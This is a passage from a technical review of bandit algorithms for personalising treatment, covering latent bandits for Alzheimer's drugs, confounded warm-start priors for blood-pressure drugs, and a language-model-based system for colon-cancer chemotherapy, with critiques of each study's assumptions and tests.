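Knowing the possible types also shortens the list of drugs, since a drug that isn't the best choice for any type is never worth giving. Mwai shows that an ordinary bandit restricted to the remaining drugs has a worst-case regret guarantee at least as good as the published one for latent bandits, but in simulations the ordinary bandit did much worse than the latent bandit. Most of the benefit of using types therefore seems to come from using each result to learn about the other drugs, which the guarantee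 doesn't account for.

### How many trials it takes to find the best drug

*Fast Treatment Personalization with Latent Bandits in Fixed-Confidence Pure Exploration* (Kinyanjui et al., 2023) presents algorithms that aim to find a patient's best drug with a set level of confidence in as few trials as possible, rather than to keep regret low. The number of trials depends on how easily the results can separate the patient's type from every type with a different best drug.

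For a drug that works with probability p in one type and q in another, the information from one trial is

D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

To identify a patient's type correctly with probability 1 − δ in the two-type example, any algorithm needs on average at least D(δ, 1 − δ)/D(p, q) trials of the most informative drug. For 95% confidence, the numerator is 2.65 and the denominator for drug A is 0.83, so the minimum is just over three trials. If A worked in 55% of trials in one type and 45% in the other, and B were no more informative, the minimum would be 132 trials, or 33 years at three months per trial.

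The drug that reveals the most about a patient's type may not be the best treatment for that patient. In the example, A separates the types better than B even if the patient belongs to the second type, for which A usually fails. An algorithm designed only to minimize the number of trials would keep giving A until it had identified the patient's type.

Kinyanjui and colleagues' main algorithm, the LLPT Explorer, calculates what share of the trials each drug should get and keeps the actual shares close to those targets. They prove that the number of trials it needs reaches the theoretical minimum as the required confidence approaches 100%. They tested it on simulated Alzheimer's patients with eight treatment options and six patient types, at confidence levels from 70% to 99%. It needed significantly fewer trials than an algorithm that had no information about types. Patients needed the most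 trials when their type closely resembled another type with a different best drug.

The LLPT Explorer had a large advantage in this test because the researchers assumed it was already known how every type responds to every drug.

### A simulator with built-in types

The simulated patients came from a simulator called the Alzheimer's Disease Causal estimation Benchmark (ADCB). Kinyanjui and Johansson (2021) built the original version from the yearly records of 870 people in a large American study, the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative. Those records include age, education, genetic data, brain measurements and ADAS13, a test of cognitive function scored from 0 to 85, where higher scores mean worse function. The simulator generates new patients whose measurements follow similar patterns over time.

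The study had little data on treatment, so the researchers added the average effect of each treatment option from published randomised trials. The options are no drug, two dose levels each of donepezil and galantamine, one each of rivastigmine and memantine, and memantine combined with a cholinesterase inhibitor, the class that includes the other three drugs.

The two original types come from the ratio of two forms of amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brains of Alzheimer's patients. The distribution of this ratio across the study's participants has two clear peaks, and the researchers assigned each person to one of them. They made each drug γ times as effective in one type as in the other, while keeping its average effect unchanged. For example, if the types are equally common and a drug lowers the ADAS13 score by 3 points on average, then with γ = 2 it lowers the score by 2 points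 in one type and 4 in the other.

The user of the simulator chooses γ and decides which drug works better in which type. For example, the user could make 5 mg of donepezil better for one type and 10 mg better for the other. The two amyloid peaks are real, but the link between amyloid and drug response was invented for the benchmark. ADCB can therefore test whether an algorithm finds types that exist in the simulation, but it can't provide evidence that real patients have such types.

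That evidence would be hard to find. A doctor who sees one patient do well on drug A and another do badly on it can't tell whether the patients differ in type or one was just unlucky. The records would need to include repeated trials of the same drugs in the same patients, preferably in random order.

Repeated trials would also test a less obvious part of the assumption, that patients of the same type are interchangeable. In the table above, every trial of A is a new draw with the same 80% or 20% chance of success. Suppose instead that A always works in four out of five patients of the first type and never works in the others. A second failure of A then gives no new information about the patient's type, but the algorithm would still lower the probability of the first type from 0.20 to 0.06.

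### Limits on switching

Even with known types, the patient may have to change drugs many times during the search, because Thompson sampling doesn't account for the last drug taken. With type probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, two successive draws pick different drugs 32% of the time. Each change may bring new side effects. It may also require a wash-out period with no drug, as Mwai, Malekipirbazari and Johansson point out in *Batched fixed-confidence pure exploration for bandits with switching constraints*.

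Mwai's solution is to plan the trials in batches and allow at most s switches within each batch. The algorithm calculates how many trials each drug should have had by now, then fills the next batch with trials of the drugs that are furthest behind, using at most s + 1 drugs. For example, if a batch has 16 trials and allows one switch, and four drugs are behind by 10, 6, 3 and 1 trials, the algorithm would schedule 10 trials of the first drug and 6 of the second.

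In simulations with eight drugs, this worked well except when the batches were large and the limit was strict. The algorithm then wasted trials on drugs it had already tested enough. One comparison ran for 100 batches of 32 trials, which would take nearly nine years if each trial were one day's symptom score. The method also starts cold with each patient, because Mwai did not combine it with hidden types. Combining the two might require far fewer trials and therefore fewer switches.

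### Learning the types from records

Earlier work on latent bandits mostly assumed that an accurate model of the types was already available. *Identifiable Latent Bandits* (Balcıoğlu, Mwai and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which an algorithm can learn such a model from past records. It replaces the separate types with a continuous hidden state, a short list of numbers for each patient.

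The method trains a neural network to identify which past patient a set of measurements came from. To do this well, the network has to pick out what stays constant in a patient while the measurements fluctuate. Its output, averaged over a patient's visits, estimates the hidden state. A separate regression for each drug, fitted only to records of that drug, then relates the state to the outcome.

Balcıoğlu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this recovers the state closely enough to rank the drugs correctly if

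- the patient's underlying state doesn't change during the period, apart from random fluctuations,
- different states always produce different measurements,
- past patients differ enough from one another in every component of the state,
- the outcome is a linear function of the state plus noise, and
- nothing outside the state influenced both the choice of drug and the outcome.

The first condition fits Alzheimer's poorly because the disease gets worse over time. The last is the usual assumption of no confounding, which doctors' records may well violate.

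The simplest version of the algorithm gives whichever drug looks best for the estimated state. If the errors in predicted outcomes are less than half the gap between the best drug and the next best, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long treatment lasts. For example, if two drugs improve a score by 3 and 2 points, the predictions must be off by less than half a point. With larger errors, the patient may stay on the wrong drug permanently.

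In fully artificial data with 100 past patients and 200 records each, the method picked the best drug at 84% of decision points, compared with 62% for a regression that ignored the hidden state. In a harder version the figures were 80% and 52%. Adding a lot of noise to the measurements lowered the method's figure to 68%.

The researchers then used a version of ADCB with eight treatments and a continuous state. New patients reached a good drug much sooner than with bandits that started cold, but an ordinary bandit did better in the long run when the hidden state fluctuated more. This was partly because every simulated patient had a unique age, so the network could identify patients by age without learning anything about their disease. Removing age from the data improved the results considerably.

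These tests were easier than a clinic would be. ADCB can simulate doctors who give stronger drugs to sicker patients, but Balcıoğlu and colleagues assigned the drugs in the past records at random, which removes confounding. The amount of data was also unrealistic. At one trial every three months, 200 records per patient would take 50 years to collect, and the 2,000 decisions made for each new patient would take 500 years.

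### Types defined by the order of drugs

Two patients may respond best to the same drug but score their symptoms differently, for instance because one tolerates pain better. An algorithm that ties each patient type to particular scores can therefore assign a patient who scores harshly to the wrong type. To avoid this, *Latent Preference Bandits* (Mwai, Carlsson and Johansson, 2025) defines each type only by the order of the drugs from best to worst for its patients.

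For each type, the algorithm looks for the average scores that fit the patient's results best while respecting that type's order. It then gives the type a probability proportional to

exp(−(sum of squared errors of that fit) / (2σ²))

where σ² is the noise variance. Suppose the first type typically scores A at 8 and B at 6, and the second scores A at 5 and B at 7. A harsh rater of the first type tries each drug once and reports 5 for A and 3 for B. With σ² = 1 and equally common types, an algorithm that relies on the typical scores gives the first type a probability of only 0.27. An algorithm that uses only the order gives it 0.73, because A did better than B.

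Using only the order makes the cold start slower, because the algorithm learns nothing about the patient's type until the patient has tried at least two drugs. A single score is compatible with any order, so the first result leaves the probabilities at 0.5 each. In the earlier example, one failure of A lowered the probability of the first type to 0.2.

Mwai and colleagues tested this on simulated patients of five types, with ten drugs and 200 rounds. When patients of the same type used the same scale, the new algorithm did almost as well as one that knew every type's exact average scores. When the scales differed, it did better than that algorithm. Tests on film ratings gave similar results, but the researchers used no real patient data.

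### A patient who fits no known type

A latent bandit always divides all the probability among the known types. Suppose A and B work as in the first example, and a third drug, C, works in half of trials for both types. A new patient responds only to C. Since C isn't the best drug for either type, the algorithm never tries it.

After five failures of A and five of B, the algorithm would be 94% sure that this patient belonged to the second type, even though fewer than one in 1,000 patients of that type would have those results. A clinic could check for a bad fit by calculating how probable the results are under the most likely type and returning the choice to the doctor if the probability is very low. The check takes time to work, because after two failures of each drug the probability is still about 6%, too high to prove that the patient doesn't fit. Balcıoğlu and colleagues suggest, as future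 work, an algorithm that detects a bad fit and switches to another method.

Carlsson, Mwai and Johansson (2026), in *Latent Order Bandits*, used film ratings to measure the effect of a bad fit between users and types. They sorted users into types by their ranking of 19 genres, then gradually replaced ratings that matched a type exactly with the users' real average ratings. The two algorithms that relied on order did better than ordinary bandits until the real ratings exceeded about 60% of the mix. With real ratings alone, they were still ahead after 500 choices, but a small error remained even after 3,000.

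This suggests that roughly correct types are useful when there are few decisions to make, as with most patients. An ordinary bandit would eventually correct the error, but too late to help a patient with ten trials. As with total regret, though, a good average can hide serious harm to the few patients who fit the types worst.

Knowing a patient's type doesn't help with a drug that is missing from the old records, because they contain no response rates for it and so it can't be placed in any type's order. The old types may also be wrong for the new drug, because patients who responded identically to every earlier treatment could respond to this one in opposite ways.

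## Blood-pressure treatment: starting from confounded health records

Hospitals have records of many patients who have taken the established blood-pressure drugs, and a new bandit could use these records to choose better for its first patients. But doctors had reasons for choosing those drugs. If sicker patients tend to get the stronger drug, their worse results make that drug look bad, a typical case of confounding. HeartSteps avoided this problem by randomising its suggestions, but doctors don't prescribe drugs at random in ordinary care.

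### How the records mislead a bandit

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 old records, half from patients with mild hypertension and half from patients with severe hypertension. Success means reaching the target blood pressure within three months. The stronger drug raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points for everyone, but doctors gave it to 80% of the severe patients and only 20% of the mild ones.

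| Patients | Success on standard drug | Success on stronger drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mild hypertension | 280 of 400 (70%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Severe hypertension | 30 of 100 (30%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
| All | 310 of 500 (62%) | 240 of 500 (48%) |

An analyst who knows each patient's severity can compare patients of similar severity and correctly identify the better drug. An analyst without severity data has only the last row, where the better drug looks 14 points worse. *Deconfounded Warm-Start Thompson Sampling with Applications to Precision Medicine* (Jaiswal, Keyvanshokooh and Cao, 2025) describes the same pattern in the choice between medication and physical therapy for chronic disease.

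If Thompson sampling adds these records to uniform priors, it starts with a probability of about 4 in a million that the stronger drug is better. New patients correct this very slowly. As they take the standard drug, its estimate falls from 62% towards its real average of 50%, but the estimate for the stronger drug stays at 48% because almost nobody gets it. On average, roughly 5 of the first 1,000 new patients would receive the stronger drug, and there would be about 100 fewer successes than if all of them had received it. Tossing a coin for each patient would have reduced that loss to 50.

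This prior has the weight of 500 patients per drug, compared with ten for the pessimistic prior on therapy B in the first section. Collecting 10,000 records would leave the gap at 14 points but cut the standard error to a third of its size, so the algorithm would put even more weight on the wrong answer.

No analysis of the last row alone can fix this. *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) explains that many different causal models can produce exactly the same records but imply different treatment effects. The records can still be used to calculate a range for each drug's true success rate, a method that *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) traces to the economist Charles Manski. The stronger drug worked for 240 of the 500 patients who took it. It might have worked for none or all of the other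 500, so its true success rate across all 1,000 patients is between 24% and 74%. The range for the standard drug is 31% to 81%, so the stronger drug could be anywhere from 57 percentage points worse to 43 points better.

A narrower range requires an assumption about how strong the hidden confounding can be, and it may be impossible to check that assumption from the records.

### Deconfounded Warm-Start Thompson Sampling

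The method that Jaiswal and colleagues propose, DWTS for short, makes assumptions strong enough to give a single estimate for each weight. For patients who took drug a, it assumes that

outcome = θₐ·Z + φₐ·H + noise

Z = Ψₐ·H + other variation

Z lists the features in the old records, such as cholesterol and heart rate, and H lists the hidden factors. The weights θₐ and φₐ are their respective effects on the outcome. The second equation means that the measured features partly reflect the hidden factors. The coefficients from an ordinary regression of the outcome on Z therefore include part of the hidden factors' effect.

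The algorithm works as follows:

1. For each drug, it applies a method called the doubly debiased LASSO to the old records. This gives an estimate and a standard error for the weight of every measured feature.
2. It keeps the features whose estimated weights are at least as large as a threshold, in either direction, and drops the rest.
3. It builds a normal prior for each drug. The kept features get their estimates as prior means and their standard errors as the measure of uncertainty. Each hidden factor gets a vague prior with mean 0 and variance 1.
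4. It then runs linear Thompson sampling on new patients, for whom the clinic now measures the hidden factors as well.

The first step's name refers to two errors: the LASSO penalty shrinks weights towards zero, and hidden factors distort them. *Doubly Debiased Lasso* (2020) corrects both if every hidden factor affects many of the measured features. Such factors make the features rise and fall together, creating a few dominant patterns in the data. The method weakens the largest of these patterns before fitting the regression, as described in *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020). A factor that affects only one or two features produces no such pattern, so its distortion would probably remain.

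Step 2 makes learning faster because fewer weights are left to estimate, but its mistakes are permanent. The LASSO bandit in the warfarin case can restore a dropped feature as data accumulate. DWTS fixes its list of features before the first new patient arrives, so if it wrongly drops kidney function, it will never learn how kidney function changes the response to a drug.

The formula printed in step 3 uses the standard error where it should apparently use the variance, which is the standard error squared. A standard error of 0.05 means a variance of 0.0025, which with a noise variance of 1 gives the old records the weight of 400 observations. Entering 0.05 as the variance reduces that weight to 20 observations. If the code follows the printed formula, the algorithm gives the records much less weight than intended, which would make any remaining bias easier to correct.

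### Two simulated tests

In the first test, Jaiswal and colleagues simulated all the data, with two drugs, three hidden factors, and 20, 40 or 100 measured features, of which only five mattered. In each of 50 runs, the algorithm started with 1,000 old records per drug and then chose treatments for 1,000 new patients. DWTS had lower median regret than linear Thompson sampling from a cold start. It also beat a cold-start version that was given the features that mattered, so the advantage came from the estimates based on old records as well as from the shorter feature list. DWTS outperformed an older UCB-type method that turns confounded records into constraints on the weights.

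The researchers did not compare DWTS with a warm start from an ordinary regression on the same records, so the test shows that the old records helped, but not that removing the confounding did. They also generated the records for each drug directly from the equations above, which contain no rule for how doctors choose a drug. The records therefore apparently lacked the pattern in the hospital example, where doctors steer sicker patients to one drug.

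Two further choices favoured DWTS. The true weights of the hidden factors came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which is exactly the algorithm's "vague" prior. The rule for the threshold also used the size of the smallest true weight, which no clinic would know. (As printed, this rule never gives a threshold above zero and so would keep every feature, but that is presumably a misprint.)

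The second test used records from 2009 to 2018 from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, which examines a representative sample of Americans. The researchers calculated each person's ten-year risk of a first heart attack, stroke or death from coronary heart disease. In each round, the algorithm chose either a blood-pressure drug or no drug for a randomly selected person. Age, sex and ethnicity served as the hidden factors, missing from the old data but available for new patients. Across 50,000 rounds and ten runs, DWTS again had lower median regret than the cold versions, especially early on.

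The outcomes in this test were not real. The simulation multiplied a person's calculated risk by 1 without the drug and by 0.4 with it, then added noise. A risk of 10% fell to 4%, and a risk of 30% fell to 12%. Because the factor was the same for everyone and the drug had no side effects, it was the best choice for every patient. A rule that gave everybody the drug without looking at a single feature would have had zero regret. The test measures how fast an algorithm discovers this one fact and hardly tests personalisation at all. (The printed reward is the factor times the risk, with no minus sign. Taken literally, it would reward the algorithm for withholding the drug, so the code presumably reverses it.)

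The choice of hidden factors also made the task easier than it would be in a clinic. Almost every health record includes age and sex, but records tend to lack factors that are harder to measure later, such as how ill the patient looked to the doctor. Jaiswal and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unrealistic to assume every hidden factor becomes measurable once the trial starts. They also list the restriction to linear models and the lack of any guarantee on regret as limitations.

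DWTS also assumes that the weights are the same for old and new patients. A hospital whose patients have changed since it collected the records would have to deal with both that change and the confounding. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) has begun to study this combination.

### The cost of a wrong prior

There is a body of theory on what happens when borrowed knowledge is wrong. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, compare Thompson sampling that uses the true prior with Thompson sampling that uses a wrong one. Over H decisions, the expected total rewards differ by at most

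2 × H² × ε × B

Here ε is the total variation distance between the two priors, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. It runs from 0 for identical priors to 1 for priors with no overlap. B is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of the best and worst arms.

The H² comes from two effects. At each decision, the wrong prior adds a chance of up to 2ε that the algorithm chooses differently than it otherwise would have, so over H decisions the chance is up to 2Hε. Once that happens, the algorithm could lose up to B at each of the H decisions.

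The result holds on average over patients drawn from the true prior. For a patient with ten decisions and outcomes of success or failure, a prior that is off by 0.01 loses at most 2 successes. At 0.05 the bound is 10 successes, which guarantees nothing because the patient has only ten decisions. With 100 decisions, the bound becomes useless at an error of 0.005. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that losses of this order can occur, although their proof needs far more treatments than decisions. The theorem therefore gives a useful guarantee only for small errors over short periods, and confounded records can produce a prior that barely overlaps with the true one.

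Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, study large errors in the prior in a much simpler setting. There are two treatments and two possible models of how they work, and the prior gives the true model probability p. They assume that no single outcome is vastly more likely under one model than under the other. Regret over T patients is then at most of order √(T/p), or √((1 − p)T) if p is close enough to 1. Thompson sampling cannot improve on either bound's order in the worst case.

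Ignoring constants, the bound for 1,000 patients is about 3 if p is 0.99, 45 if p is 0.5 and 316 if p is 0.01. For the stronger drug in the hospital example, p is 4 in a million, so the bound exceeds the number of patients until there are about 250,000 of them.

Simulations in *Information-Directed Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) show the same weakness in a contextual bandit. After a strongly biased warm start from 20 or 50 old records, a greedy algorithm and Thompson sampling both did worse than a rule that also gives credit for informative choices. With 100 records, the warm start was accurate and UCB did best. More data removed the bias, apparently because the bias came from which actions the old policy had favoured and not from false outcomes, but more data alone doesn't remove confounding.

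### Learning how much to trust old data

*Warm-starting Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) shows that UCB algorithms can fail as badly as Thompson sampling, even though they explore uncertain arms. In the paper's example, one arm always gives the same reward, both in the old data and in reality. The other looks slightly worse in the old data but is slightly better in reality. If UCB treats the old data as its own observations, the time before it tries the better arm can grow exponentially as the difference between the arms shrinks.

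The UCB1 formula from the first section shows the effect. Suppose drug A averages 0.50 both in the records and with new patients, while drug B averages 0.45 in the records but would average 0.55 with new patients. For simplicity, every outcome equals the drug's average in that group.

| Old records per drug | First new patient to get drug B |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about number 1,900 |
| 2,000 | about number 7,100 |
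| 4,000 | about number 37,000 |
| 8,000 | about number 490,000 |

The uncertainty bonus grows only with the square root of ln t, so each doubling of the records delays drug B far more than the previous doubling did.

ARRoW-CB, the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues propose, uses new outcomes to choose how much weight to give the old data. It starts with a list of candidate weights, ranging from old data only to new data only. For each weight, it finds the policy that would have done best on the weighted mixture of old and new data. It then selects the weight whose policies have performed best on new patients so far and uses it for the next patient. With a small probability ε, it ignores the policy and chooses an arm at random.

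To compare policies fairly, ARRoW-CB divides each observed outcome score by the probability of choosing the treatment that led to it. If a treatment had a 10% chance of being chosen, its outcome counts ten times, to represent similar patients who received other treatments.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the algorithm's average regret is never much worse than if it had ignored the old data, however biased those data are. The theorem requires that the old data include the outcome of every possible action for each case, that old and new cases have the same mix of features, and that the algorithm explores at random with probability ε. Most health records fail the first condition because they contain only the outcome of the treatment the patient received. The warfarin records come closer to meeting it, because doctors eventually found each patient's right dose and so revealed which choices would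 have been wrong.

Zhang and colleagues tested ARRoW-CB on 524 classification datasets turned into bandit problems, with ten kinds and degrees of error in the old data. It had the best results overall. Simply following the old data worked better when they were perfect, and ignoring them worked better when they always pointed to a wrong action. In the second case ARRoW-CB came close, particularly when the researchers raised ε from 0.0125 to 0.1. In a clinic, that change would mean choosing treatment at random for one patient in ten instead of one in eighty. A clinic can find out that its old records are misleading only if some patients receive treatments the records don't recommend.

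### Why the limit on bias has to come from outside

Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, prove that no bandit algorithm can do better than UCB when the records are accurate and also do no worse when they are biased, unless it is given a limit on the bias in advance.

Their proof uses two treatments with normally distributed outcomes and no patient features. In the first situation, treatment 1 is better by T^(−β), where β is between 0 and ½, and the old data are accurate. Ordinary UCB has regret of order T^β ln T. An algorithm that improves on this by a factor of T^ε, where ε is now a small positive number, must rarely give treatment 2. In the second situation, the old data are identical, but treatment 2 is slightly better for new patients. Only trials of treatment 2 could reveal this, and the algorithm makes too few of them. Its regret is then at least of order T^(1−β),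 which for large T is worse than the √T, up to logarithms, that UCB guarantees. Even an unlimited number of old records would not help, because they are the same in both situations.

ARRoW-CB doesn't contradict this result, even though it needs no limit on the bias. Cheung and Lyu point out that without patient features, its guarantee is of order T^(2/3), no better than a simple method that ignores old data. For T = 10,000 patients, ignoring constants, T^(2/3) is about 464, while √T is 100. ARRoW-CB has an advantage when there are many possible policies to choose from.

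If experts can supply a limit V on how far each treatment's recorded average may be from its true one, Cheung and Lyu's algorithm, MIN-UCB, can use the records safely. It computes two scores for each treatment. One is an ordinary UCB score from new patients only. The other pools n old and N new outcomes:

pooled score = average of all outcomes + √(2 ln(2t/δ) / (N + n)) + V·n/(N + n)

The last term allows for the largest bias that V permits, and δ sets the confidence level. For each treatment, the algorithm takes the lower of the two scores. It then gives the treatment with the highest result. If V is large, the pooled score is the higher of the two and goes unused, so the algorithm behaves like ordinary UCB.

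For each inferior treatment, the records reduce the bound on regret by

n·Δ·max(1 − ω/Δ, 0)²

where Δ is how much worse the treatment really is, and ω is V plus the amount by which the records overstate its average. Take 500 accurate records of a treatment that is worse by 0.10. They save 50 successes if V is 0, only 12.5 if V is 0.05, and nothing if V is 0.10. The theorem requires independent outcomes with limited noise and a V that is truly large enough. Under those conditions, Cheung and Lyu show that hardly any improvement on it is possible.

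The direction of the bias matters as well as its size. If the records make an inferior treatment look even worse than it is, the bandit rejects it sooner. *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (2025) includes a simulation of this kind, in which old data exaggerate the best arm's lead.

In the hospital example, the bias is in the opposite direction. The records overstate the standard drug's effectiveness by 12 points, so V must be at least 0.12 and ω at least 0.24. This is more than twice the real difference of 0.10, so the saving is zero. Setting the limit high enough to cover the bias would protect new patients from it, but they would still face a cold start.

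The clinic could try to measure the bias in its records by randomising some patients first, but this can take as many patients as a new comparison of the drugs. Estimating each drug's real success rate to within 5 points with 95% confidence would take about 385 patients per drug. Those 770 patients would probably be enough to show which drug was better without the records, since a difference of 10 points would be nearly three standard errors.

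### Different limits for different features

Records may be reliable about some effects but not others. For example, doctors' choices might distort the apparent effect of anything related to severity but barely affect estimates of how age changes the response. *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single limit on the total error in the weights fails to use such knowledge. Given only this limit, even an algorithm that knows exactly what unlimited old records would show has worst-case regret at least of order min(ρT, √(dT)), where ρ is the limit and d the number of features.

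They therefore allow a separate limit for each feature or combination of features. Like MIN-UCB, their algorithm computes one score from new patients alone and another from pooled data, then uses the lower. If rewards are linear and the limits are correct, it never does much worse than a standard algorithm that ignores the old data, and it does better when the records are plentiful and reliable on the features that determine the choice of treatment. *Hybrid Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandits with Probabilistically Triggered Arms* (2025) offers a similar fallback for decisions that combine several arms.

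If the limits are too tight, the guarantee for the pooled score no longer applies. Han and colleagues also give a version that estimates the limits from old and new data together, with its own regret guarantee. This version can't do much for the first few patients, because the evidence of bias comes from their outcomes.

DWTS could also keep a second score, estimated only from new patients. At present it combines old and new data in a single posterior, so it has no way to detect that the debiasing has failed and return to a cold start. A clinic could at least widen the prior for the features it trusts least, so that fewer new patients are needed to correct its errors.

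## Colon-cancer chemotherapy: priors made with language models and synthetic patients

Much of the information hospitals have about their patients is in doctors' notes, which a bandit can't use until they are converted into tables. In 2025, Nessari and Bozorgi-Amiri described a system that does this with a language model. The system chooses chemotherapy for patients who have had surgery for stage III colon cancer, which has spread to nearby lymph nodes but not to distant organs. They present it as a way to overcome the cold start, but tested it only in simulations.

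### From clinical notes to starting values

The system works in four steps:

1. A language model reads each note and fills in a table with the patient's characteristics, treatment and outcome. The prompt includes three to five worked examples.
2. A generator learns the patterns in this table and produces synthetic patients.
3. For each treatment, a separate model learns to predict the outcome from the patient's characteristics.
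4. A bandit takes its starting values from the old records and then chooses treatments for simulated patients.

For the first step, Nessari and Bozorgi-Amiri compared two language models on 25 notes with known correct entries. DeepSeek-R1 filled in 93.2% of the fields correctly, and Llama 3.1 filled in 82.7%. Even at 93.2%, a record with ten fields has about an even chance of containing a mistake, if mistakes are independent. Both models were 8-billion-parameter versions, small even for 2025. Today's leading models are far stronger, so these results don't show how well current models can read clinical notes.

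The generator in the second step consists of two neural networks that train against each other. One invents patient records and the other tries to tell them from real ones. As a check, the researchers trained a separate classifier to do the same. Given one real and one synthetic record, it ranked them correctly about 55% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. (The abstract calls this "55% accuracy", which makes a good result sound like a poor one.)

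Realistic records don't necessarily add information, since a generator that copied the real ones would also pass this test. Suppose only four patients over 80 took a certain drug and two of them did well. The standard error of that success rate is 25 percentage points. With 400 synthetic patients modelled on those four, the standard error would appear to be 2.5 points, although nobody has learned anything new about the drug.

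In the third step, the best outcome models predicted 84.3% of outcomes correctly. They gave extra weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for someone with their characteristics, which reduces confounding only by factors in the table. The test set included both real and synthetic patients, so the 84.3% partly measures how well the models predict generated outcomes. The test also covered only the treatment each patient had received. A model can do well on it without being able to identify the better drug, for instance if tumour stage largely determines who relapses.

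The fourth step supplies the prior. For LinUCB, the starting values for treatment a are

Aₐ = λₐI + Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ

bₐ = Σ rᵢφᵢ

θₐ = Aₐ⁻¹bₐ

where the sums run over selected old records, φᵢ and rᵢ are the features and reward of patient i, I is the identity matrix, and λₐ sets how strongly the weights θₐ start near zero. This is the same as letting the bandit treat the old patients itself. Take a single constant feature, λ = 1, and 50 old patients with an average reward of 0.6. Then A is 51 and b is 30, so the bandit starts with an estimate of 0.59 instead of 0, and its exploration bonus is a seventh of what it would be from a cold start. Every old record counts as much as a new patient, so misleading records would do the kind of damage described in the blood-pressure case.

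KernelUCB, another bandit in the paper, predicts a patient's reward from earlier patients who had the same treatment, giving more weight to those who resemble the new patient. A neural version trains its network on the old records before it starts. In the linear and kernel versions, a treatment's starting values come only from patients who took it, and the outcome models are limited in the same way. The system therefore has no prior for a new therapy, although the paper includes novel therapies in its definition of the cold start.

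### Did the prior help?

Nessari and Bozorgi-Amiri ran six algorithms on simulated patients, with these average rewards:

| Algorithm | After 1,000 rounds | After 5,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| KernelUCB | 0.56 | 0.60–0.61 |
| Neural bandit | 0.53 | 0.56–0.57 |
| LinUCB | 0.36 | 0.35–0.36 |
| UCB without patient features | 0.26 | 0.25–0.26 |
| Best arm so far, with a random choice one time in five | 0.21 | 0.21 |
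| Random choice | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The table shows that patient features were useful in this simulation and that a linear formula captured only part of their effect. It can't show whether the prior helped, because the paper never compares an algorithm with and without it. Testing this would require running KernelUCB both ways on the same simulated patients and reporting the rewards for the first few dozen patients.

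The paper's descriptions suggest that the prior had little effect or was missing from these runs. The printed procedures for all three contextual bandits start with no data. In the runs used to tune KernelUCB, the researchers describe the choices in the first 20 or so rounds as nearly random, with rewards that sometimes fell to 0.16. They write that the neural bandit "had to learn the reward structure from scratch", which is hard to reconcile with training on old records. The code may differ from the printed procedures, but a bandit with an informative prior would not choose nearly at random for its first 20 patients, the patients a warm start is supposed to protect.

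The evaluation is also circular, because the outcome models that determine how simulated patients respond were trained on the same body of records as the prior. If those records made a better drug look worse, simulated patients would do worse on it too, and the bandit would score well for withholding it.

A bandit isn't necessary in this simulation, because a policy that gave each patient the treatment with the best predicted outcome would achieve the highest possible expected reward from the first patient on. None of the six algorithms does this, so it is unclear how close 0.60 is to the maximum. A fairer test would take the prior from one hospital's records and the outcomes from an independent source, preferably a randomised trial.

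### The treatments match those of trial N0147

The bandit's options have the same letters and drugs as the arms of N0147, a North American trial whose data are described in the US National Cancer Institute's *NCT00079274 D2 Data Dictionary*.

| Arm | Treatment | What happened in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| A | Oxaliplatin with fluorouracil and leucovorin | Continued to the end |
| B | Irinotecan with fluorouracil and leucovorin | Closed in 2005 |
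| C | Six courses of A, then six of B | Closed in 2005 |
| D | A plus cetuximab | Continued to the end |
| E | B plus cetuximab | Closed in 2005 |
| F | C plus cetuximab | Closed in 2005 |
| G | "Locally directed therapy" | Added in 2008 for patients with a mutated or unreadable KRAS gene |

The match suggests that the researchers used the trial's records, or at least its design, though they describe their case as a hospital modernising its treatment decisions. They also list arm G as an option, but according to NCI the patient's own doctor chose the treatment in that arm, so recommending it amounts to leaving the decision to the doctor.

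N0147 stopped early because cetuximab was very unlikely to prove beneficial. Among patients without a KRAS mutation, 71.5% of those who received cetuximab were alive and free of cancer after three years, compared with 74.6% of those who did not. No subgroup clearly benefited. Across all patients, cetuximab raised the share with severe side effects from 52.3% to 72.5%. The report of PRODIGE 22, a later trial of chemotherapy before surgery, cites N0147 as one of two large trials that found no benefit from cetuximab after surgery (*Neoadjuvant FOLFOX 4 versus FOLFOX 4 with Cetuximab versus immediate surgery*).

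The irinotecan arms looked no better. In *Comparison of FOLFIRI with or without cetuximab*, Huang, Nair and colleagues (2014) found that patients in arm B did worse over three years than doctors would expect with arm A. Patients who received cetuximab with irinotecan tended to do better than those on irinotecan alone, but the group was small and the difference could be due to chance. The Spanish *SEOM-GEMCAD-TTD clinical guidelines for the adjuvant treatment of colon cancer (2023)* list oxaliplatin with fluorouracil or a similar drug as standard treatment, which corresponds to arm A.

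These published results would make a much better prior than an even chance for each arm. If a bandit chose at random among A to F for its first 20 patients, about 17 would get something other than arm A, and 10 would get cetuximab. If cetuximab adds as many severe side effects to the other regimens as it did to arm A, about two of those 10 would have a severe side effect they would otherwise have avoided. The bandit would not learn from these side effects, because its reward leaves them out. Nessari and Bozorgi-Amiri acknowledge that a single score is a simplification and suggest adding side effects and quality of life.

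In the simulation, KernelUCB earned three times the reward of random choice, but in the N0147 trial the two arms that continued to the end differed by only about three percentage points. If the reward represents anything like survival without cancer, the simulation probably exaggerates how much patients can gain from a better choice among these drugs.

### Using a language model as the source of the prior

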